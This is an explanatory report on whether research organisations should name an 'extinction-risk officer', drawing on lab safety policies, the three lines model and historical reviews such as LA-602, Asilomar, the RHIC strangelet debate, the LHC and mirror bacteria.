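# Whose job is it to prevent human extinction from new technologies? Dedicated roles in research organisations

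## What it means to make extinction risk someone's job

Extinction risk is the chance that an event or a technology kills every human. Asteroids and supervolcanoes contribute to it, and research may too. Physicists worried about it before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and again before they switched on large particle colliders. Biologists and AI developers have since worried about their own work. Universities and companies employ many people to prevent fires, spills and injuries in their laboratories, but few employ anyone whose job is to look for ways the research could kill everyone.

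Suppose a laboratory plans an experiment, and one researcher thinks it has a tiny chance of causing human extinction. The others think the researcher has made a mistake. Who must look into it, who may hold up the experiment in the meantime, and who answers for the decision to go ahead?

Existing safety rules already assign part of this job. The University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Policy* (2026) makes everyone in a laboratory, including visitors, share responsibility for spotting safety problems. Anyone who believes their work could harm people or infrastructure must suspend it and tell the laboratory's director immediately. Faculty and staff also have the authority and the duty to stop any activity that presents an "immediate danger" to people in the room or the public. Work can resume only after the director, a safety committee and the university's Environment, Health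 & Safety office have verified the precautions. If people disagree about whether a problem is serious enough to stop work, the assistant vice president for that office decides. The person who leads the laboratory remains "ultimately accountable" for its safety and cannot delegate that accountability.

These rules suit an immediate danger, such as a leaking gas cylinder, much better than the colleague's worry. The experiment is still only planned, and the disagreement is over a piece of physics or biology that a campus safety office may have nobody able to check. The policy comes closest to this case when it requires Michigan's department chairs to ensure that someone evaluates new laboratory processes for safety before they start. A chair could fully comply without anyone considering whether a process might cause human extinction.

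### What the words cover

Catastrophic risk is broader than extinction risk because it covers any harm on a very large scale, up to and including extinction. The US Congress made much the same distinction in a 2022 law. *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the US Code defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events bad enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Philosophers often use "existential risk" to include a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects that leaves survivors, so "extinction" is the clearer word when that is what one means.

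An officer responsible only for preventing extinction could approve an experiment that started a pandemic killing one person in ten, because that would be a catastrophe but nowhere near extinction. The officer also couldn't learn much by counting past cases. In *Extinction of the human species*, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge notes that extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have no precedent, which leaves deep uncertainty about how likely it is. Laws and company policies set their own thresholds, usually well below extinction. For example, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the NIH, the main US funder of medical research, describes a ban on federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work on a biological agent that risks certain listed outcomes and could have "significant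 negative societal consequences".

In this report, a research organisation is a university, institute, national laboratory or company that does research, or a funder that pays for it. There is no standard title for a named person whose duty is to find and act on extinction and catastrophic risks in an organisation's research, so this report calls that person an "extinction-risk officer". A chief risk officer is a senior executive responsible for risk management across a whole organisation. That post is broader and much more common, and although it is best known from banking, universities have chief risk officers too. The University of Ottawa's *Roles and responsibilities*, a training module for laboratory workers, directs people with questions about their safety duties to the chief risk officer's office.

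### Three routes to disaster

Research could lead to a catastrophe in three ways, and an on-site reviewer can spot some of them much more easily than others.

The experiment itself might do the damage, without any leak or misconduct, if the apparatus works as planned but sets off a process that nobody can stop. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists "a catastrophic physics accident" alongside war as a possible human cause of extinction. A competent reviewer inside the organisation can read the plan and redo the calculation, but the calculation may rest on theory that nobody has tested under those conditions, often because the experiment is meant to test it.

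Accidental release is the route that inside reviewers can see best. A dangerous agent, such as a virus, escapes the laboratory on a worker's glove or in a worker's lungs. Reviewers can inspect the cabinets, read the training records and look at reports of near misses. At Michigan, the laboratory's director must record each near miss on a form. Reviewers can't tell from inside how far an escaped pathogen would spread, but they can spot faults such as a broken seal without knowing that.

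Even if an experiment goes well and stays contained, someone may use the published result to do harm years later. Dual-use research is research meant for good ends whose results could also serve to cause serious harm. US officials described the worry in the Federal Register (2014) as a risk that "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" from the life sciences could be put to such use. A reviewer can judge what a result would let a skilled reader do, but does not know who the readers will be or what another laboratory will add to the work. Martin Rees, an astrophysicist who has written on these dangers for two decades, told Physics Today in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) that one can detect somebody building a nuclear weapon, "but a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen."

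Biologists already organise their safety work along similar lines. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* separates accidents from misuse, which may be inadvertent or deliberate. SCI's *WHO Framework sets out to mitigate risks and unlock benefits* reports that the framework rests on three pillars: biosafety, which aims to prevent accidents; laboratory biosecurity, which aims to protect dangerous material from theft and misuse; and oversight of dual-use research. None of the three is meant for an experiment that is itself the catastrophe. That is reasonable in biology, where a microbe has to leave the dish to hurt anyone outside the room, but a physics laboratory could not simply copy the scheme.

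An inside reviewer can influence how research is later used only before it is published, by asking the scientists not to run an experiment or to withhold some of the details. After that, the organisation has no more control over the result than any other reader.

### Looking, judging, stopping and answering for it

People who say that somebody should be "responsible" for extinction risk may mean any of four things. The first is a duty to look, which means that a person who doesn't examine the experiment has failed at the job. The second is the expertise to judge what they find. The third is stop authority, the formal power to halt work without first getting the consent of those who run it. The fourth is liability, which means that somebody pays, loses a post or goes to court afterwards.

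A post can have one of these without the rest. The University of Waterloo's *Defining Health & Safety Mandates and Services* (2024) assigns each safety task to particular roles. For managing the hazards of work in a given area, the supervisor or lead researcher is responsible, department management is accountable and makes the final decision, and the safety office's expert is "consulted". That expert may understand the hazard best but has no power to decide. For research that needs a federal licence, such as work with radiation, the safety office is instead both responsible and accountable.

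Two organisations could advertise for an extinction-risk officer and mean quite different jobs. In one, the officer reads proposals and writes memos that the laboratory's director may ignore. In the other, an experiment cannot go ahead until the officer is satisfied. The difference would presumably matter to a colleague with a worrying calculation.

Liability for ordinary accidents gives people a reason to be careful in advance. At Michigan, outside agencies can fine the university unit or the individuals concerned, and the unit pays if it ignored established precautions. Nobody can collect a fine after human extinction, so liability can deter people from risking it only through earlier penalties for skipping the review or filing a false one, or through liability for smaller accidents that the same carelessness would cause.

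US biology policy now relies on penalties of the kind described earlier. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, every party to a project must review it and attest that it falls outside the prohibited categories before funding or work may proceed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, as writing that "researchers, institutions and funders will be held accountable" for evaluating and reporting such research. The attestation obliges signers to check the project, under threat of penalty, but does not give them the expertise to do so.

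### The three lines model

The three lines model, a standard way for large organisations to divide up risk work, helps show where an extinction-risk officer would sit. It separates those who do the work, those who oversee and challenge its risks, and auditors who check both. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, published the first version in 2013 as the "three lines of defense". The current version, in the IIA's *Statements of Position*, dates from July 2026. Mims (2026) finds in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is unchanged.

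When a virology group wants to grow a dangerous strain, the group leader and the people at the bench are the first line. They own the risk, so they write the procedure, train newcomers, maintain the safety cabinets and stop when something looks wrong. The university's biosafety office is the second line. Its staff know about containment in general. They read the group's plan, inspect the room and speak up if they think the precautions are too weak. Internal auditors are the third line. They later check whether the group follows its own procedure and whether the biosafety office carried out the inspections it reported, and they report what they find to the university's governing board. They don't decide whether the group may grow the strain. The board sits above all three lines and decides how much risk the university will accept.

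An extinction-risk officer would most naturally belong with the biosafety office. Under the model in the IIA paper that the July 2026 statement replaced, the scientists doing the work would still be responsible for managing the risk, even if the organisation appointed specialists. The model would also limit the officer's independence. Independence here means that reporting lines, pay, and rules on appointment and dismissal protect a reviewer's judgement from people with a stake in the work. A direct line to the board gives a risk officer some independence, but second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", in the IIA's words, because advising on and challenging decisions is part of managing.

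Auditors are more independent because they do not make management decisions. An auditor who halted an experiment would be making one, and could not afterwards give the board a disinterested opinion of it. Within this model, no single insider can both hold the authority to stop work and be a fully independent check on its use.

The risk-management writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that the 2026 definition of the second line, which includes "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", would fit the finance department and arguably production supervisors. He also doubts that risk managers are checkers at all, and sees them as helping others make decisions. A laboratory that calls an officer "second line" therefore still has to decide whether that person advises the scientists or polices them.

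In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) observes that it is not always clear who in an AI company is responsible for managing risk, and suggests the three-lines model as a remedy. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns the roles to a head of research who reports to the chief executive, a chief risk officer who reports to the board or its risk committee, and a chief auditor who reports to the board or its audit committee. Developers that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) can satisfy it with a similar scheme, in which executives such as the head of research manage the risks their own work creates, and another executive, who "must not also be responsible" for research or products, does the monitoring. These arrangements accompany frontier safety frameworks, developers'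 published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

### Officers, committees, auditors and regulators

An officer is one person with a continuing duty, so laboratory staff can call that person on any working day, and everyone knows who is responsible if nothing happens. A committee brings more kinds of knowledge to a case, but it usually acts only when it meets, on what people bring to it. It is also prone to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act. Michigan uses both. Committees monitor how departments correct safety failures and pass unresolved cases upward, while one assistant vice president settles disputes over stopping work.

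An auditor checks whether the officer and the committee did what they were supposed to do. A regulator is outside the organisation and gets its power from law, so it can forbid work or impose fines even if the managers object. Funders fall in between. They cannot ban an experiment that somebody else pays for, but for many laboratories losing a grant has the same effect as a ban. The 2026 US biology policy works mainly through funding, and it gave agencies 90 days to set up a single independent review body outside the institutions that do the research.

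### Studying the risk and being responsible for it

A handful of academic centres work on extinction full time. The best known is Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started in 2012. In the university's founding announcement, Price spoke of "shifting some probability from bad outcomes to good ones." The physicist Daniel Holz later founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago.

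These centres do research, teach and give advice. According to Physics Today, CSER's staff have worked inside government agencies and joined role-playing exercises with military leaders, and the first class of its master's programme had about 30 students from 14 countries. Chicago runs a summer fellowship and an undergraduate course called "Are we doomed?". CSER's *About us* lists its aims as studying and reducing extreme risks, collaborating with industry and policymakers, and building a community of researchers. The list does not include approving or stopping other people's experiments. If the colleague in the opening example worked at Cambridge, CSER might be an excellent place to find someone who would take the calculation seriously, but those aims would not oblige anyone there to check it or entitle them to delay the experiment.

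Holz told Physics Today that physicists "have a moral responsibility to engage" with catastrophic risks from science. That may well be right, but a responsibility shared by the whole profession doesn't assign anyone to read a particular proposal. Governments can leave the same gap. The 2022 US law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress every ten years. That duty is real, but it covers risk to the whole planet, and most experiments take much less than ten years to plan.

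So who should have the job in a given organisation? There are four main answers:

- A named officer should have it: an organisation whose research might carry such risks should give one person the duty to look for them and act on them.
- Every researcher should have it, as part of the ordinary ethics of doing science; Sundaram's chapter *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, which looks to research culture as a form of governance, belongs to this family.
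- Outsiders should have it, whether regulators, funders or an independent review body, and the organisation that wants to do the research should not make the final decision.
- Nobody should have it, and research organisations should not create a duty of this kind at all.

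## How past research was checked for the risk of ending humanity

Since 1942, scientists have investigated at least four times whether research might cause a catastrophe or kill everyone. They did so before the first atomic bomb test, in the early days of genetic engineering, at two particle colliders, and most recently over bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Nobody involved seems to have had a job that required them to check. Colleagues raised some of the concerns, and one came from the letters page of a magazine.

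### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project (the US wartime programme to build the atomic bomb), raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the surrounding air. If that fusion gave off enough heat to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

Teller and other physicists on the project checked the risk themselves. The best-known account of their reasoning is report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It is dated August 1946, a year after the test, so it may not match the wartime calculation exactly.

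The three asked whether burning air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Electrons in air that hot give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Wherever the three were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused every time they collided hard enough, and that each fusion released about as much energy as any likely reaction could. Even on these assumptions, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature.

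But the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Above about 100 billion degrees, the air would lose only 1.6 times as much energy as it gained, which the three called disquieting. To reach that margin, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, and no bomb then planned came anywhere near doing so. In a ball that large, the electrons would also lose extra energy to the escaping light.

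They still concluded that there was a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some less simple way. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that they also wanted further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Later physicists did that work, and in 1979 two of them calculated that igniting the sea would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times more deuterium than it contains.

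It is much less clear who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. According to Buck's article, as quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, Compton would not go ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth was more than "approximately three in one million", and calculation then "proved the figures slightly less".

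Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, denied that any such figure existed. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in 1976. When Kent asked again in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced it. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that Compton did give the figure and considered a risk of that size roughly the limit of what was acceptable. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. The public could not object to that limit because the question was kept secret until years later.

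Some of the checking was done by whoever was available. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Los Alamos, recalled that shortly before the test a man asked him to check the arithmetic behind the probability that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The arithmetic seemed correct to Hamming, but he doubted the formulas for how readily oxygen and nitrogen react, since nobody could have done experiments at those energies. The man replied that he wanted only the arithmetic checked. When Hamming confided in a friend, the friend told him not to worry because no one would ever blame him.

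Nobody had the job of settling the question, either. AI Impacts quotes one of the scientists complaining that the worry had got into a document that went to Washington, where every so often somebody noticed it and sent the question back down to the scientists. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist who admitted to knowing little nuclear physics, raised a similar worry about an underwater test in a letter that reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. The letter may have prompted LA-602 five months later, but nobody has shown that it did.

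### Biologists pause their own experiments

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into live *E. coli*. Other biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory and harm people, and talked him out of it.

The US National Academy of Sciences then formed a committee, chaired by Berg, to evaluate the risk. According to AI Impacts, the committee asked in 1974 for a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA combined from different organisms. The committee could not enforce the moratorium, and many biologists disagreed with it, but they complied. The next year, scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California, with 12 journalists present, to decide whether to lift it. They agreed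 that most of the work could resume under strict guidelines, but that experiments with highly pathogenic organisms or toxic genes should not proceed. The NIH made the guidelines a condition of its funding.

Unlike the bomb physicists, these biologists had no theory good enough to settle the matter by calculation. "Nobody could say zero risk," Berg recalled in 2015, although most of the committee privately thought there was little or none. The biologists could, however, start with the safer experiments and learn from them, which is impossible if the first failure would burn the atmosphere. As the experiments proved mostly safe, many of the guidelines were relaxed. Berg said in 2007 that the committee had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible with "no data as a basis for deciding".

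Berg had a direct stake, since Berg's own experiment started the alarm, and the case shows that insiders do not always clear their own work. Asilomar also led to written rules that a funder enforced and, in time, to biosafety committees at individual institutions, whereas the bomb physicists' calculation produced no lasting rules or committees. However, Berg's colleagues were worried about an outbreak, a kind of harm that safety offices already understand, so nobody had to develop a new way of thinking about human extinction.

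### A letter to *Scientific American*

The collider case began in 1999, when Walter Wagner, a member of the public, wrote to *Scientific American* about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start. He asked whether the collider, which smashes gold nuclei together, might make a black hole. The magazine printed a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who ruled that out but said it was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider might make strangelets. Wilczek added that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but questions about RHIC's safety then spread through the media, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

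Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. Most theory suggests that, if they exist, they would carry a positive charge and sit harmlessly inside a cloud of electrons. But a stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb one nucleus after another, and could grow until it had consumed the Earth.

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the disaster scenarios. Wilczek was one of them, and the lead author, Robert Jaffe, later said he took part "to pay the wages of his sin". All four had research grants from the US Department of Energy, which also funds Brookhaven. Their October report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), declared the scenarios "firmly excluded" and saw no reason to delay the collider. A few years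 later, Jaffe told a student that no scientist who understood the physics had ever thought the collider dangerous, and that the committee was an attempt to take the public's fears seriously.

A second review came from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its physicists did not run RHIC, but they also had a stake because CERN was planning its own heavy-ion collisions.

### What the Moon's survival proves

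Both reviews relied on the cosmic-ray argument, which treats nature as having already run the experiment. Piet Hut and CSER's co-founder Martin Rees had used it in 1983 to ask whether a collider could tip empty space itself into a different state. In the strangelet case it runs as follows:

1. Cosmic rays include iron and heavier nuclei. They strike the Moon's surface directly, because it has no atmosphere to stop them.
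2. Over the Moon's 5 billion years, about 10²⁸ of these collisions have been between iron and iron. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.
3. If RHIC were going to make even one dangerous strangelet, about 10¹⁷ of them should have formed on the Moon already.
4. A single one could have consumed the Moon, and it is still there.

The CERN review, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), found a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, any strangelet produced moves onward at close to the speed of light and would probably break apart in its next collision. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest and survive, which means the Moon's survival might not show that RHIC was safe.

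Dar and colleagues closed the gap by considering cosmic rays that occasionally collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from such collisions would drift in interstellar gas and end up inside new stars, which they would convert into strange matter in something like a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again. On that assumption, the chance of producing a slow strangelet is below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years. They called this "a safe and stringent upper bound".

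### 120 expected deaths

Kent objected that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is not small. The world's population was then about 6 billion, so if the risk were as high as the bound allowed, the expected number of deaths would be 120 (2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹). By ordinary risk analysis, running RHIC for ten years would then be at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people, and no government would have approved a collider that was certain to do that.

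The published bounds, as Kent lists them, varied enormously with the assumptions about how strangelets form. The last column multiplies each by 6 billion.

| Review | Assumptions | Upper bound on risk, ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, first version | Case I | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1 |
| | Case II | 10⁻⁴ | 600,000 |
| | Case III | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 120,000 |
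| Revised version | Case I | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| | Case II | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| | Case III | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Dar and colleagues | Fast destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| | Slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues said that Cases II and III still left "a comfortable margin of error". Case II was a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but at their own risk bound, the expected number of catastrophes over that period would be one. Kent attributes such statements to confusion.

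These numbers are upper bounds, inferred from the fact that something has not been observed. They are consistent with a true risk of zero, which is what current theory predicts. Kent acknowledges this and doesn't claim that RHIC would kill anybody, but objects to offering an upper bound, on its own, as reassurance. Kent's test is to ask whether one would go ahead knowing that the risk was that high.

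To find a better threshold, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which limit the risk of an event that might kill about five people to one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to the whole human population gives a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Also counting the people who would otherwise live over the next billion years lowers it to 10⁻²².

Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent takes more seriously the objection that the calculation leaves out benefits, since a collider might lead to a discovery that saves many lives. Kent replies that such benefits could justify some risk but can't support the claim that the risk is negligible. Another objection is that such strict limits would stop far more than colliders. Kent doubts this, and thinks that more theoretical work and some cautious trial experiments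 could have lowered RHIC's bounds a great deal. That seems right for RHIC, but no method discussed in these reviews could show that a risk is as low as 10⁻²², and a limit that nobody can show they have met is not much use to whoever decides whether an experiment goes ahead.

After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the comforting phrases, said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, and based their argument on theory. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response, but the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the original version. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought authorisation again, and in April 2003 its website still linked to the unamended paper. Kent wanted acceptable limits to be agreed in advance, through a process that included experts with no stake in the outcome. Brookhaven had also appointed its committee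 to write only one report, and nobody was responsible for telling the people who had relied on that report that it had changed.

### When the safety argument might be wrong

Kent took the bounds at face value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far anyone should trust such a number in the first place. A risk calculation gives the probability of disaster if the calculation is right. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

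P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so you give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, you put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000. The first term is then just under 10⁻⁹, and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The same applies to Bethe's "simply impossible", which sets P(X|A) to zero but does not change the second term.

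A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that top journals do. They also count around 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far higher than a bound of 2 in 100 million. Physicists can make mistakes even when they work very carefully and the stakes are high. In 1954, Los Alamos designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout from the explosion killed a Japanese fisherman.

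RHIC's safety case also had a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year. But the experts who wrote and read the original reviews had missed the flaw.

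The weak point in this calculation is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is. It could be low, because a flawed proof that a collider is safe does not make the collider dangerous. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total risk would be close to the report's own figure. The formula therefore can't be used to work out the actual risk. But it does show that a reviewer who reports one in a billion has left out the larger part of the question, and that a second, independent argument may be more useful than making the first more precise.

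CERN came close to doing this for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which also drew public alarm and a lawsuit. This time the main fear was black holes, and physicists gave three arguments, each needed only if the ones before it failed. Any black holes the collider made would be tiny and should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. If they were somehow both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter.

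Ord and colleagues praised the layering but did not think it was enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the whole argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, then the chance of disaster if it was unsound would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantive argument for a figure that low. Critics say this kind of reasoning can be used against anything. In *Unknown unknowns*, Crease (2016) complains that people who invoke unknown dangers to close colliders do science a disservice. Ord and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection. They concede that dropping a pencil might also end the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no plausible mechanism either way the two possibilities cancel out. For strangelets, however, a working physicist had described a mechanism in print.

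CERN also said it had assigned a group of particle physicists, none of them involved in the LHC experiments, to monitor new speculation about collisions, which Brookhaven apparently had not done. This group was the closest thing to a standing post in any of these cases, but it covered only one machine and its members were still particle physicists.

### A secret report and a public one

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, compared LA-602 with the RHIC review. The bomb physicists wrote LA-602 in secret for other scientists, worked through the mathematics, and admitted at the end what they could not rule out. Busza and colleagues opened the RHIC review with a non-technical summary and moved the physics into appendices. Yudkowsky called the review "a work of public relations", written by people who already knew what answer they were supposed to reach. He mostly blamed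 the public, because scientists who admit to any uncertain danger put their funding at risk. He argued that an honest assessment is therefore possible only if the project is classified and the public doesn't see the report for fifty years.

Years before RHIC, a small group of physicists examined whether an accelerator at Berkeley might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. In 1994, the FBI put two physicists who had written about the Berkeley experiments for a magazine on a watch list of possible Unabomber targets.

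LA-602 and the report by Busza and colleagues are more alike than Yudkowsky suggested. LA-602 also opens with its conclusion, in the abstract. Yudkowsky quotes it as leaving open a "distinct possibility" of some other kind of burning, but the report says "distant probability", which is much weaker. Busza and colleagues also made awkward admissions in public, including that they knew of "no absolute barrier to the rapid growth of a dangerous strangelet", if one existed and a collision produced it.

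Yudkowsky's readers raised other objections. One suggested that the bomb physicists could be candid because a wartime project would get its money anyway, so secrecy may have had little to do with their candour. The same reader pointed out that voters would have to agree to pay for research whose dangers they were not allowed to know, which sounds harder than persuading them to accept a small risk openly. Hal Finney, another commenter, noted that society cannot use a secret assessment to decide anything unless it hands the decision to a committee that also meets in secret. Finney added that secrecy would not reduce the bias of physicists who had spent years getting a machine built. Yudkowsky replied that the claim was only that, other things being equal, a classified analysis is better than none.

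Teller, who co-wrote LA-602, was the keenest advocate of the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, yet Finney thought the world had been lucky that its writers were not committed to the bomb tests going ahead. Sam Cohen, a physicist who was there, remembered Teller telling colleagues that a hydrogen bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, with a safety margin of about ten. When somebody asked how accurate the data were, Teller smiled and said they might be off by a factor of ten, an error as large as the safety margin.

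### Mirror life

Recently a group of biologists published a warning about creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to do. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and a few researchers had begun working towards whole cells.

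Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might get past the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. In December 2024, 38 scientists described this danger in the journal *Science* and in an accompanying technical report of about 300 pages. Several had at first doubted that the risk was serious. No laboratory director had appointed them, unlike the RHIC committee, which Marburger appointed. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts to do so.

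In 2025, after the warning, the Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a conference on the subject and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but neither institution can stop a laboratory from doing the work. Still, the warning came years before anyone was likely to be able to build such a cell, whereas the RHIC review came out when the machine was nearly ready to run. The scientists also gave their warning in public, even though it set back their own research plans somewhat, which counts against the idea that scientists need secrecy to be candid about risks.

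### Reviews that nobody had to carry out

Every one of these reviews took place without an extinction-risk officer. The atmosphere did not burn, the colliders have run for years, and recombinant DNA turned out safer than Berg's committee feared. This is evidence that such officers are unnecessary, but people know about these cases because somebody spoke up, and a worry that a junior researcher kept quiet about would leave no record.

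Warnings about a risk sometimes have little effect. Since about 2005 some of the astronomers and enthusiasts who search for alien civilisations have wanted to send messages as well as listen. Others fear that this could attract something hostile. In 2006 the science fiction author David Brin wrote that calls for a conference on the risks had been largely ignored. According to AI Impacts, a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted principles in 2007 that would have left the decision to a broadly representative international body, but they were never adopted. Later conferences ended without agreement, and people went on transmitting until at least 2017. The danger may well be tiny, but nobody had the job of assessing it or of telling the senders to wait.

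At Brookhaven, an officer responsible for preventing human extinction would have had to ask about strangelets while the collider was still being designed, years before Wagner wrote to a magazine. The officer would also have had to go back to the government when Busza and colleagues withdrew their claim of a comfortable margin of error.

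## The case for a named officer inside each research organisation

Supporters of a named officer make four arguments. First, people who share a responsibility tend to leave it to each other. Second, an organisation would bear almost none of the harm from human extinction, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Third, an insider sees plans early. Fourth, an officer who stays in the job gets better at it.

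### Leaving it to somebody else

In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrates the first argument with a medical appointment. One person books the appointment, another tells the doctor, and a third clears it with the insurance company. If the third person is off that day, the patient gets a large bill, and nobody in particular is at fault. Critch expects that humanity could die out in much the same way. He says a failure is far easier to fix if there is "somebody whose job was clearly to make that not happen".

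The best-known evidence that people leave it to others to act is an experiment reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). The murder of Kitty Genovese in New York prompted the experiment. Newspapers said that 38 neighbours watched the attack and did nothing, though later researchers have questioned that account.

Darley and Latané put each student alone in a small room to discuss college life over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. All the other voices were recordings. In one, the speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. The student could not hear whether anyone else was reacting. To report the emergency, the student only had to leave the room and tell an assistant sitting at the end of the corridor.

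| Who the student thought could hear | Students | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help.

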